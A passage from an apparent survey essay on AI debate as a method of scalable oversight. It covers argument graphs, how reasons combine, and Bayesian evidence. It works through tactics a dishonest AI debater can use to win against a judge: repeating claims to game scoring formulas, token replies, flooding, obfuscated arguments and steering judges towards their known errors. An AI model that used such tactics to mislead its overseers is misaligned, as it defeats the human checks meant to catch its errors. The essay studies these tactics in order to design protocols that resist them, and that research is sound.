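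A graph can also hide things that a judge should take into account. In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed four professionals a system that turns documents into a graph of claims, evidence and the assumptions connecting them. The lawyer pointed out that one Supreme Court ruling outweighs any number of lower-court rulings, and the immunologist wouldn't treat a paper as established evidence before peer review. Links that only mark support would hide both distinctions. Vink and colleagues conclude that a coherent structure gives people something to examine but is no evidence that the reasoning is sound. The participants only watched and commented on a demonstration, so the study couldn't show whether a graph would have misled them.

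The main evidence against the idea that a graph's rigorous look strongly sways readers comes from Graphionale, where people reading graphs of verbal puzzles accepted wrong explanations less often than people reading text. But no one had written those explanations to exploit the graph format.

### What a test of the premise would vary

Researchers could extend Liu and colleagues' design to test the premise directly. Each judge would read one debate, as either a transcript or a graph, with one side's arguments either left plain or rewritten in a more persuasive style. If the premise is right, the rewriting will change verdicts less for judges who read graphs than for those who read transcripts. The rewritten side should be right in half the debates, and the opponent should be able to respond to the rewritten arguments. The test would also need many more than four stories, with the speaking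 order reversed in half the debates on each story.

If a program extracts the graph from rewritten prose, the test measures how much of the style survives extraction. If the debaters write the graph's claims themselves, they can look for tricks that suit a graph, which is the harder and more realistic case. The researchers would need to test both.

Researchers would also need to separate the effect of a graph's appearance from the effect of its content. They could show some judges the graph and others the same claims and links as an indented text list, and include arguments with a known flaw, such as a conclusion that supports itself. If judges rated a flawed argument as more rigorous when it was drawn as a graph, the drawing would be acting as a persuasive style.

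A smaller shift towards the rewritten side would not be enough, because a judge who guesses isn't swayed by style. The researchers would also have to report accuracy, and repeat the test with debaters of different skill, as Khan and colleagues did. If better debaters make judges more accurate with transcripts but not with graphs, then the graph has removed something that was helping the honest side, even if it has also made the tricks less effective.

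Judging by the uncertainty in Liu and colleagues' estimate, such a test would need around 1,300 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that a graph had completely removed the 8.6-point shift, or about 5,200 if the graph only halved it. Model judges would be much cheaper, but they differ so much from one another, and perhaps from people, in which arguments they prefer that their results might not carry over to human judges.

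## Arguments whose strength lies in the whole

The fourth premise in the case for a graph is that a judge can assess an argument part by part without losing anything. Irving and colleagues' example of counting primes fits this premise, because the judge can check either half of the count alone. Other arguments depend on how their parts combine. Selya (2022), a US appeals judge, considered such an argument when a man convicted of felony murder claimed that the evidence against him was too weak. The man's claim had some plausibility when each fact was viewed in isolation, but Selya rejected it because "the whole is sometimes greater than the sum of the parts".

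Automated fact-checking gives some evidence on the premise, because many systems split a claim into smaller ones, check each and combine the results. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in this field, reports that splitting can improve accuracy but also adds noise, and that none of the surveyed work offers a condition under which splitting is sure to preserve the truth of the original claim. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) notes that a bad split can produce a wrong verdict even if the system checks every part correctly.

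### Five ways in which reasons combine

How much an argument loses depends on how its reasons combine. Philosophers of argument distinguish several ways reasons can combine, which the table illustrates with the pump example.

| Pattern | How the reasons work | Example | How an opponent defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | Each needs the others | The seal was past its service life, and a seal that old is worn | Refute any one premise |
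| Convergent | Each counts separately | One engineer photographed damage to the seal, and another measured it | Refute every reason |
| Cumulative | Each adds a little, and none is enough | Six instruments gave slightly odd readings | Refute enough of them, or show that they aren't independent |
| Conductive | Reasons for and against need weighing | Replacing every old seal now would prevent failures but stop production | Show that the balance tips the other way |
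| Inference to the best explanation | One account explains the evidence better than its rivals | A worn seal explains the leak and the noise, and a bent shaft explains only the noise | Offer a better account |

According to *Linked Argumentation*, an entry by the French research laboratory ICAR, Walton valued the distinction between linked and convergent reasons because an opponent has to refute them differently. Ordinary support links don't show this difference. If debater A's two linked premises each have their own support link and debater B refutes one, a formula such as DF-QuAD still counts the other as support, even though that premise is useless alone. Joining linked premises with a shared bracket, as Cullen and colleagues' students did, would fix this, provided that whoever draws the graph can tell which premises are linked.

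Analysts often can't tell whether premises support a conclusion separately or jointly. Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, discusses an example by the philosopher James Freeman. A man's swimsuit is wet and his hair is plastered down, so he has presumably been swimming. The two premises can reasonably be read as separate reasons or as one joint reason. Yu and Zenker (2022), in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, examined the usual tests for telling the two apart and called the problem unsolved. Freeman (2024) defended the distinction, replying that analysts should work out how the parts fit together before asking how well they support the conclusion. If specialists disagree about two short sentences, an extractor will make mistakes too, and each mistake changes what the opposing debater has to refute.

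Walton and Gordon (2017) describe cumulative arguments as ones in which each premise gives some support on its own and each added premise strengthens the conclusion. Cumulative arguments can look just like convergent arguments on a graph, because both have several support links to one claim. They differ in whether any single reason would be enough to establish the claim.

The philosopher Carl Wellman introduced the term "conduction" in 1971. According to the definition quoted in *Wellman And Govier On Weighing Considerations In Conductive Pro And Contra Arguments* (2010), it is reasoning from premises about an individual case to an uncertain conclusion about that same case, without appeal to other cases. In one of Wellman's examples, you ought to take your son to the movies because the film is ideal for children and will be gone by tomorrow, even though your lawn needs cutting. ICAR's *Conductive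 Argument* points out that another speaker could accept all the same reasons and reach the opposite conclusion. A judge could therefore agree with every claim in an argument graph and still not know the answer, because the disagreement is about how much weight each reason should get.

Some philosophers doubt that "weighing" describes this well. Hitchcock considers it only one way to judge whether the conclusion follows. Trudy Govier, who developed Wellman's ideas, reports in *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument* that Harald Wohlrapp prefers to treat the pros and cons as stages in an ongoing discussion. On that view, a transcript would preserve those stages, which a finished list of reasons leaves out.

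Inference to the best explanation depends on comparing explanations. Bex, van Koppen and colleagues illustrate this in *A Hybrid Formal Theory of Arguments, Stories and Criminal Evidence* with a Dutch case in which a man died from a gunshot to the head during a scuffle at the home of his daughter's former boyfriend. The prosecution claimed the boyfriend shot him. The boyfriend claimed the dead man's wife had pulled a gun from her purse, and that it went off when he pushed her hand away. The body fits both stories, so it favours neither. The angle of the bullet and the type of casing might favour one, but a judge can see that only by considering both stories together.

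### Six clues about the pump

Suppose the judge in the pump debate starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the seal was worn, a 20% probability. Debater A points to six abnormal readings from just before the failure, for vibration, temperature, pressure, flow, noise and power use. Each is twice as likely if the seal was worn as if it was sound. The readings come from separate instruments and are independent once the judge knows whether the seal was worn.

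In such cases, Bayes' theorem gives the odds after seeing a piece of evidence as the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With a likelihood ratio of 2, one reading turns odds of 1 to 4 into 2 to 4, or a probability of 33%. Six readings multiply the odds by 2⁶ = 64, which gives 64 to 4, or 94%.

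| Abnormal readings | Probability of a worn seal, separate instruments | Probability of a worn seal, one shared unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 33% |
| 6 | 94% | 33% |

A judge who checks the graph's six claims one at a time will correctly find that none of them establishes that the seal was worn, but would be wrong to conclude that A has shown nothing. The recursive rules that Barnes and colleagues used at OpenAI make this mistake easy, because the last disagreement decides the whole debate. B could choose to dispute the vibration reading and truthfully object that vibration doesn't prove wear.

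In this version of the example, the problem is the question, and splitting the argument does no harm by itself. A judge loses nothing by asking how much more likely each reading is with a worn seal than with a sound one, and then multiplying the answers. But the rule for combining scores has to suit the evidence. If someone sets DF-QuAD's scores so that one reading raises the root from 20% to 33%, six readings raise it to only 73%.

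The last column of the table assumes that the six readings come from a single monitoring unit with a suspected fault and are always wrong together. Five of them then add no evidence beyond the first, and the answer returns to 33%. DF-QuAD would still give 73%, because the graph hasn't changed.

A tree in which every claim has one parent can't record the shared source. "The monitoring unit was working" supports all six readings, so it needs six parents. Writing it out six times makes it look as if B has to refute six claims instead of one. A could keep the tree by grouping the readings under a new claim, "The unit's readings point to a worn seal", but only someone who already knew about the unit would do this, and a formula would still count six supporters below the new claim. This limitation is specific to trees. *Modelling Accrual of Arguments in ASPIC+* (Prakken, 2019) describes a framework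 in which an argument can be any graph without loops, and is a tree only if it uses no premise twice.

### Judging whole accounts

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. O. Quine argued that experience bears on our beliefs as a whole, a view called holism. If so, we can never tell from a surprising observation alone which belief to give up, which is a general reason to doubt that anyone can test claims one at a time. In the pump debate, the inspection that found the seal intact counts against wear only if the inspectors looked at both faces, used a suitable instrument and had the right seal. Debater A can keep the claim that the seal was worn by giving up any one of these assumptions.

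Claim graphs can often accommodate this kind of holism, because two debaters take most background beliefs for granted and a graph can include the few they dispute. Claim 4, "The inspectors looked only at the outer face", is an example. This becomes difficult when the debaters dispute so many background claims that none is firm enough to test the others.

Psychologists have found that jurors, too, judge whole accounts. Pennington and Hastie (1987) argue in *Explanation-Based Decision Making* that people facing complex evidence build a causal summary of it and can't assess what a statement means in isolation. They call a trial the prototype of such a task because the evidence is massive and arrives in a scrambled order. They propose that the verdict rests on the summary rather than on the raw evidence. In a criminal trial the summary is usually a story, so the theory is called the story model.

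In later experiments by the two psychologists, people who gave one judgment at the end of a case reasoned as the story model predicts, while people who gave a judgment after each block of evidence adjusted a running estimate instead. Asking a debate judge to rate a graph claim by claim may therefore change how the judge reasons as well as what the judge sees.

That change could be an improvement. The story model describes how jurors decide, without claiming that they should decide this way. In the same experiments, verdicts shifted when the evidence was easier to form into a story, although people remembered it equally well. Bex and colleagues warn that a coherent story can be more believable than a less coherent one with better evidence, so people may accept a good story over a true one. A skilled liar in a free-text debate could exploit this.

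Many debate experiments have used questions about fiction, where splitting an argument into separate nodes can lose meaning. Suppose a ship's doctor in a story says "A wise decision, sir" to the captain on four occasions, and the judge must decide whether the doctor admires the captain. Each quotation is praise when read alone, but two of the decisions killed members of the crew, and by the fourth remark a reader hears contempt. The early remarks make the last one sound like habitual mockery, and the last one changes how the early ones sound, so a judge cannot weigh any quotation before reading the others. A dishonest debater can still enter the four quotations in a graph as accurate nodes that all support admiration. *SoK* notes that in fact-checking, decomposing a text can preserve its truth but lose what it implies.

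Motive is easier to split into separate claims than tone. Suppose the doctor later gives the captain a fatal dose, and the judge must decide whether it was revenge or a mistake. Bex and colleagues describe a complete story as one in which events give someone a goal, the goal leads to an action and the action has consequences. Each of these parts can be a claim supported by a quotation. The judge still has to compare the revenge story with one in which the doctor was exhausted and made a mistake, and the dose fits both.

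Judges may still be able to answer such questions from fragments. The judges in the New York University debates were usually right after seeing only a small part of each story. But the debaters had explained in prose how those fragments fitted together, and some of the questions presumably depended on a single passage.

### Adding reasons up

Dung's original rule for attack graphs lets each argument stand or fall alone. Verheij drew attention in 1995 to arguments that lose individually but survive as a group, and disputed the philosopher John Pollock's denial that reasons add up in this way. Logicians call this adding up the accrual of reasons. Prakken, in *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning*, sets out three principles that any treatment of it should satisfy:

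1. A combination can be weaker than its parts. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go jogging, but for some runners the two together are pleasant. Two witnesses who agree may also deserve less trust than one, if they belong to a group that tends to back up each other's lies.
2. Once a combination applies, its parts no longer count individually.
3. A flawed reason drops out before the rest combine.

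In Prakken's 2005 model, the program tests each reason for flaws, combines those that pass, and compares the result with the combined reasons on the other side. The model can therefore represent the cumulative case for the pump, where six readings together can defeat an objection that would defeat any one of them.

The drawback follows from the first principle. If the strength of a combination can't be calculated from the strengths of its parts, somebody has to judge it directly. B might defeat any of the six readings, so the judge could face any of 63 combinations. Prakken's 2019 version collects the surviving reasons for a claim into one set instead of building an argument for every subset, but somebody still has to supply the strength of that set. The judge therefore has to make the overall judgment that splitting was supposed to avoid, though with a clear list of which reasons survive.

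Counting reasons would be less work for the judge, who would have no extra ratings to make. *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (2018) shows how a simple form of accrual, based on the number of arguments, can fit into Dung's theory, so that two arguments for a conclusion strengthen each other against a single rival. But the count would be the same for six instruments as for one unit that reports six values.

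### Shared sources, rival explanations and Bayesian networks

A graph can show a shared source if it has a node for it. *Subjective Logic and Arguing with Evidence* (Oren, Norman and Preece) presents a framework that treats sensors as explicit sources of evidence. *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and colleagues, 2018) attaches an accuracy node to pieces of evidence such as a witness statement. The statement has a likelihood ratio of 99 if the witness is credible and 1 if not, in which case the court learns nothing from it.

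The same numbers work for the monitoring unit. Suppose the unit has a one in three chance of working, and a broken unit shows abnormal readings half the time whatever the state of the seal. The readings then have a combined likelihood ratio of just under 2, which gives the 33% in the table. If an engineer confirms that the unit works, the ratio rises to 99 and the probability to 96%. If the engineer finds it broken, the probability drops to 20%. The most useful question in the debate is therefore whether the unit works, but the tree doesn't include the unit.

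This gives the judge only one more claim to assess, though the graph gains six links and is no longer a tree. The hard part is discovering that the source is shared, which B has to do because A has no reason to mention it.

Rival explanations also need nodes. Suppose B argues that a bent shaft made the pump fail, and that a bent shaft would produce the six readings just as often as a worn seal would. If the judge began with 20% for the seal, 20% for the shaft and 60% for neither, the readings raise the seal and the shaft to 49% each. An attack link from "The shaft was bent" to "The seal was worn" shows that the two conflict but not that they explain the same evidence. Showing that requires a link from every reading to each explanation, and the judge has to rate six readings under three possibilities instead of two. The graph still omits explanations that nobody proposed.

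A Bayesian network does all of this at once. It is a graph whose nodes are uncertain statements and whose links carry probabilities, and software updates every node when new evidence arrives. The direction of the links affects how many probabilities someone has to supply. If they run from cause to effect, here from the seal to the readings, the pump example needs 13 numbers, one starting probability for the seal and two for each of the six readings. If they run from the readings to the seal, as in a claim graph, the seal needs a probability for each of the 64 combinations of readings. The network also includes starting probabilities, so a low one still counts when the evidence is strong. In an example by Fenton and colleagues, a suspect on an island of 10,000 people matches a DNA profile that one person in 1,000 shares. The match raises the probability that the suspect left the trace to only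 about 9%.

Their main example is the Simonshaven case, in which a Dutch court convicted a man of killing his wife on a walk in the woods. The husband said that a stranger had jumped out of the bushes and knocked him unconscious. After the trial, it emerged that another man had killed three women in the same area. Four researchers spent about 26 hours in total building a Bayesian network for the case, and they left out some of the evidence. Meester (2019) argues in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court* that a Bayesian analysis of a full case isn't feasible and that putting actual numbers on the probabilities raises serious problems. For a debate judge, the network replaces one difficult judgment with dozens of small ones, and the final percentage may look more objective than those judgments are.

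### Stories with arguments attached

Lawyers have charted evidence since John Henry Wigmore's work in the early twentieth century. A Wigmore chart links each piece of evidence to the conclusions it supports, which exposes weak steps. Bex and colleagues object that it also breaks up the rival accounts of what happened. In their chart of a shooting, "the boyfriend had a gun" and "the boyfriend fired" are separate reasons for guilt, and the chart doesn't show that he needed the gun in order to fire it. It also omits the quarrel that led to the scuffle, because the quarrel isn't evidence for anything on the chart.

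Their hybrid theory keeps both forms. Each side tells a causal story that explains the main facts, and arguments from the evidence support or attack particular events in it. Arguments can also attack the story's plausibility, for example by noting that mothers don't usually carry guns in their purses. A judge can read a whole account and check any part of it. In the pump example, A's story would be that an old seal leaked and caused the failure, and B's that a bent shaft caused vibration, which led to the failure. The log, the inspection and the readings would be attached to the parts of each story they are relevant to.

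*Editors' Review and Introduction* (Prakken, Bex and Mackor, 2020) compares six analyses of the Simonshaven case, all based on the same court documents. Four of them show the benefits and drawbacks of each method.

| Method | Result | What it recovers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments and counterarguments | A list of the disputes on which the verdict depends | Where exactly the sides disagree | No overview, and no systematic treatment of uncertainty |
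| Bayesian network | 74% probability of guilt, below the analysts' threshold of 95% | Dependence between pieces of evidence | Many subjective numbers, hard for non-specialists to follow |
| Bayes' rule with dependent evidence in bundles | Guilt not proved beyond reasonable doubt | Protection against counting evidence twice | Little detail about how the evidence inside a bundle interacts |
| Stories with arguments attached | The story of guilt beats two rival stories | The overview, and questions the defence never answered | More than 50 arguments, and no systematic treatment of uncertainty |

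The results differ partly because the analysts had different aims and made their own estimates. Prakken and colleagues don't treat them as a controlled experiment, and nobody knows which answer is true. Still, the choice of structure seems to influence the verdict when the evidence is this tangled, as do small choices within a method. The editors note that the analyst who bundled the evidence might have put the probability of guilt above his own threshold if he had set the starting probability differently.

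Bundling is probably the most useful of these ideas for a debate judge. The judge rates the six readings from one unit as a single item, which requires no software and little extra reading. The hybrid theory recovers more, but a judge with ten minutes can't check 50 arguments.

### Which questions lose most

Calculations and other questions with checkable steps lose the least when their arguments are split into parts. *SoK* describes VeriFin, a program that compares financial claims with filed data and passes the arithmetic to an automatic solver. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. Questions with several strong, independent reasons also lose little when split, because a judge who confirms one reason doesn't need to check the others.

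Diagnoses, such as why a pump failed or who committed a crime, lose a moderate amount when they are put into a graph, but much of the loss can be recovered. To recover it, the judge has to ask how far each clue shifts the odds, and the graph needs nodes for shared sources and rival explanations. When debaters leave these nodes out, a graph of clues that look independent can be further from the truth than a single clue.

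Practical and moral choices lose more when split into separate claims, because people can agree on every reason and still disagree about the balance. Splitting helps the judge find the considerations but doesn't settle how much each one matters. Questions about tone, irony and character probably lose most, since the meaning of each piece depends on the others and a judge can't reliably score any piece alone. For any kind of question, judges could rate each claim alone and again after reading the whole debate. If the ratings change a lot, the question is poorly suited to a graph that a judge reads piece by piece.

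## How debaters can exploit a formal structure

A debater trained on verdicts will learn whatever wins them, including how to use the rules of the format. The fifth premise in the case for a graph is that structure helps an honest debater more than a dishonest one. Testing this premise requires identifying which tactics each rule rewards when a debater defending the wrong answer knows the rule well.

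Under DF-QuAD, the formula that computes each claim's strength, adding an argument in favour of the main claim never lowers that claim's score. This makes corrections predictable, but it also means a debater risks nothing by adding another supporting claim, however weak.

### Repeating a claim

In the pump debate, before debater A answers the inspection, the main claim that the pump failed because its seal was worn starts at 0.5. The log entry supports it with a strength of 0.3, and the inspection attacks it with a strength of 0.8. The main claim ends at 0.25, so A loses.

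Now A adds reworded copies of the log entry, such as "The seal had outlived its rated life" and "The seal was overdue for replacement". Every version is true, and a scorer that looks at them separately gives each one 0.3.

| Versions of the log claim | Main claim under DF-QuAD | Main claim under quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.355 | 0.481 |
| 3 | 0.429 | 0.505 |
| 4 | 0.480 | 0.569 |
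| 5 | 0.516 | 0.664 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the debater wins with the fifth version under DF-QuAD and with the third under quadratic energy, which adds strengths up. As long as the inspection has a strength of 0.8, no number of copies can lift the main claim above 0.6 under DF-QuAD, but under quadratic energy the claim's score keeps climbing towards 1 with more copies.

Repetition distorts scores even when no one is trying to exploit it. Jin and colleagues found that models discussing a question often produce near-duplicate claims, which can push scores to their limits. Their filter measures the similarity between sentences numerically. It first drops new claims that are too similar to those one level up, then claims that are too similar to others answering the same parent. If the first step would reject every new claim, the filter keeps the least similar one. In an adversarial debate,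 this exception would let a debater with nothing new to say add one more claim.

The filter can also remove good arguments. Six instruments that each gave an abnormal reading would produce six very similar sentences. If the filter kept only one, a judge who should be 94% sure of a worn seal would be 33% sure. The filter may also remove a reply that differs from the claim it denies by a single word ("The inspectors never measured the inner face"), because measures of sentence similarity often rate a statement and its denial as close. It does nothing about weak claims that differ from one another. Sixteen unrelated reasons with a strength of 0.1 each would lift the main claim to 0.507.

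Another remedy is to merge similar claims and average their scores, as one forecasting system does. Five versions at 0.3 then count as one claim at 0.3, and A is back at 0.25. But averaging lets A lower the score of B's objection by posting a weak version of it, such as "Someone glanced at the seal and saw nothing wrong". If the weak version scores 0.2, the merged objection falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the main claim rises to 0.40. Using the highest score in each group instead of the average would prevent this.

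### Replies that only have to exist

Some rules depend on whether an objection has an answer, but not on how good the answer is. Under the definition of structural sufficiency in *GRASP*, a single attack on an objection neutralises it. A can therefore neutralise the inspection by replying "Inspectors sometimes make mistakes", which has a strength of only 0.1 in the table. The graph is a chain in which this reply attacks the inspection, which attacks the main claim.

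| Rule | Main claim before the reply | Main claim after the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Structural sufficiency | Fails | Stands |
| Grounded extension | Rejected | Accepted, unless B attacks the reply |
| GRASP's graded formula | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| DF-QuAD | 0.25 | 0.29 |

One token reply has much less effect under the graded formulas, but a debater can send ten. Under DF-QuAD, ten replies of this strength reduce the inspection from 0.80 to 0.28 and raise the main claim to 0.51. Under the grounded extension, B has to answer all ten, because a single undefeated reply defeats the inspection. GRASP's definition, though, is meant to describe how arguments stand in a given graph, and no debater in its test debates was trying to exploit it.

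Claims without attackers are also sufficient by default under GRASP's definition, and OpenAI's recursive rules treated an ignored objection as conceded. Such defaults keep debates short, but they favour whoever writes more. If A posts twelve claims and B has room to answer five, the other seven stand unexamined. Judges reading prose may also favour unanswered claims. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* suggests that its judges needed less quoted evidence in debates than in consultancies because an opponent's failure to refute a claim made it more believable. Unlike a formula, though, a judge reading prose can still decide that a claim was too trivial to deserve an answer.

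A limit on the number of claims reduces flooding but also restricts the honest side. With a limit of four, the debater with six independent readings can show only four, which leaves the judge at 80% instead of 94%.

Large graphs also leave the judge little time for each claim. A judge with ten minutes for a graph of 60 claims has ten seconds for each. If the judge opens 15 of them at random, the chance of finding the one decisive objection is 25%. The usual answer is that the honest debater will point to it, which in theory makes the size of the record almost irrelevant. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose one debater writes out the result of each of a million steps in a computation, and the other names one step as wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits that identify the step, then one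 bit each for its result and two inputs, for a total of 23. They prove that for every problem debate can solve in their model, the judge needs to read only about as many bits as the logarithm of the length of the question. But their model assumes all-powerful debaters, so the opponent can always find the faulty step.

### When nobody can point to the error

Real debaters may not be able to find the flaw in an opponent's argument. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, report that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, though neither knows where the error is. They call this an obfuscated argument.

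Suppose an argument depends on all of its 200 steps, and each step independently has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that all 200 are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the argument is probably broken. Yet a judge who checks ten steps has about a 90% chance of finding no error. The honest opponent can say only that each step has a small chance of being false. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument of the same length, and the two cases will look almost identical to the judge.

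Barnes and Christiano describe how to build such arguments in formal logic. Let F be the false conclusion. The dishonest debater picks a statement S that neither side can settle and that is about 50% likely to be true, then claims "S" and "S ⇒ F". The symbol ⇒ means "if the first, then the second", and a claim of this form is false only when the first part is true and the second is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two claims is false, and nobody knows which. To defend either claim, call it C, the debater picks a new unsettled statement T and claims "T ⇒ C" and "(T ⇒ C) ⇒ C". If C is true, both new claims are true. If C is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on T. The debater then defends each new claim in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and only one is false, so an opponent who picks one at random will find the false claim about once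 in a thousand debates.

A more familiar example uses a number that is the product of two huge primes. The dishonest debater claims it has no prime factor below some point and none above it. The honest debater can prove with a standard test that the number isn't prime, but saying which of the two claims is wrong would amount to locating a factor. Barnes and Christiano consider this case too simple, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than running the test. Their physics questions worry them more, because they could apparently construct obfuscated arguments for all of them, and the honest arguments were long too. One honest argument tree had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident at the end of a branch to side with the honest debater.

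The small differences also make scoring difficult. Suppose a step is 98% likely to be true and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the higher probability to what turned out to be true, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore recommended a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. With a logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater gains 0.02 points in each of the 98 cases and loses 5.3 in each of the other two, so the honest debater scores higher on average. Their rule against going in circles, which makes a debater give up part of the score to choose the next topic, can discourage the search for a flaw. If each choice takes away 1% of the score and a random choice finds the flaw once in 1,024 tries, searching loses points on average.

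The team noticed this strategy only after structured rules had blocked the easier ones. In free text, a dishonest debater can still use those easier tricks, so they have less need for a 1,024-step argument. A tree also puts each step in its own box, so people can see how many there are and how little checking any one of them reveals. But Barnes and Christiano found obfuscated arguments in free-text debates too. Writing the 200 steps as an essay makes them harder to count but no less plausible. Prose lets a judge fall back on an overall impression, which helps if the judge has good instincts about the subject, but judges in AI debate usually don't because the debaters know more than they do.

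Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can justify trust only in arguments that are short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold up unless they contain many flaws. A judge with time to check every step could skip the debate and have each side write out its whole proof.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea of a robust argument into a protocol. The prover breaks claims into parts, and the estimator only has to say how likely each part is to be true.

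1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest figure is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into a few sub-claims, with a simple rule for combining them.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A program works out what these new probabilities imply for the claim and compares that with Bob's earlier figure. If the gap is in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to its size. If it is in the other direction, she loses.
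5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 on it for higher stakes.
6. At the last level, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to pick one and would miss the flaw nine times out of ten. Here he can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true and correctly implies that the original claim is false. If Alice continues with a true sub-claim, Bob is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way again, he is off by 0.01. Alice earns almost nothing because she can't point to a probability that is badly wrong.

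An honest Alice needs a stable argument, meaning that if each sub-claim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the combined answer has at most a probability of ρ × ε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. Suppose Alice argues that a drug works because most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. Reversing that majority would require a quarter of the supporting studies to be wrong, so ρ is 4. For a chain of 200 necessary steps, ρ is 200, because one wrong step is enough to break the chain.

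The paper proves that if Alice can answer every sub-question correctly and her breakdown is stable, she can count on a positive expected payoff against any Bob. It also proves that if she is dishonest, there is always a Bob with somewhat more computing power who keeps her average payoff close to what her correct answers alone would earn, even when her breakdown is unstable. But a true argument can lose if every available way of breaking it up is unstable. The paper suggests checking mathematical proofs separately, with software.

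The guarantee has other limits. It is an average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so training has to find it. In the proof, the computation Bob needs grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims in a step. With ten sub-claims, that factor is over a billion. The main theorem was wrong in the first version of the paper because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's authors corrected the error in the July 2026 version.

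The follow-up, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), removes some of these limits with simpler rules. Alice breaks up her claim and says which sub-claims are true. Bob can either show that the breakdown is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or choose a sub-claim to pursue. In their example, the claim holds if most published papers support it. If Alice lists two thirds of the papers as supporting when there is no majority, at least a quarter of her list must be false entries, so Bob can check one at random and catch her at least one time in four. If she lists 50 papers out of 99, a single false entry could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he objects to the breakdown instead.

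With these rules, honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every individual question. The number of repeated debates needed to catch a lie grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels in the debate. With three levels, that is about 64 debates for ρ = 4 and 125,000 for ρ = 50. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking it questions. In the 23-bit result, judges can ignore nearly all of a huge record because the honest debater knows where the error is. They need many answers when that debater has to guess.

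The theory has had one discouraging trial. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) as prover and estimator on questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed. In a sample debate, the estimator answered close to 0.5 at every level, and the prover's last sub-claim was barely related to the one before it. Guan and Hou call the failure structural, but they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy labels among its likely causes. They trained the estimator to match another model's labels instead of on the protocol's own payoffs, and they didn't include deliberately obfuscated arguments. Their result shows that the protocol is hard to train with limited resources, but it is weak evidence about whether the protocol stops obfuscation.

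### When the judge makes the error

All of these proofs assume that the final human judgment is correct. Suppose a judge always misreads one kind of statement, which makes up 2% of the statements a debate could end on. If debates ended on random statements, 2% of verdicts would be wrong. But a dishonest debater who knows the weakness can steer every debate towards a statement of that kind. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, which argues that systematic errors like this could let dishonest debaters win, and that a varied jury might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues found in their own tests that when most copies of a model judge held the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error.

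The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats such mistakes as a weak point of debate. Its *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the sources, and its *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* discusses how to partially strengthen a protocol against them. Stability also helps, because an honest debater who can foresee that the judge will misread one of the supporting papers can leave that paper out and still have a majority. She can't leave out any step in a chain of 200.

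A judge can get correct answers to its queries and still use them badly. In one small experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented continents, three times each. The judge had never seen the descriptions of the continents but could ask another model whether they supported a statement. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Questions the judge could ask | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
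|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | not tested |

Both judges did worse after checking a little than after checking nothing. The larger judge went from about 6 wrong verdicts in 318 to about 28 after a single question. The smaller judge's error rate rose from 18.6% to 21.4%, which is small enough to be chance. The larger judge's new mistakes came mostly from answers that undermined a true statement. For example, it asked whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute", and the checker answered no because the text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it. A poor checker explains part of this problem. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the liar and then believed the rest.

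These were prose debates, and a graph could make the second mistake more tempting. A dishonest debater can fill a branch with accurate, irrelevant claims, and a judge who opens two or three will find them all accurate. Letting the opponent choose what the judge checks would be safer, as would asking the judge to check the link as well as the claim. The judge would still need some skill, because exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it, as Liu and colleagues point out. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), likewise found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

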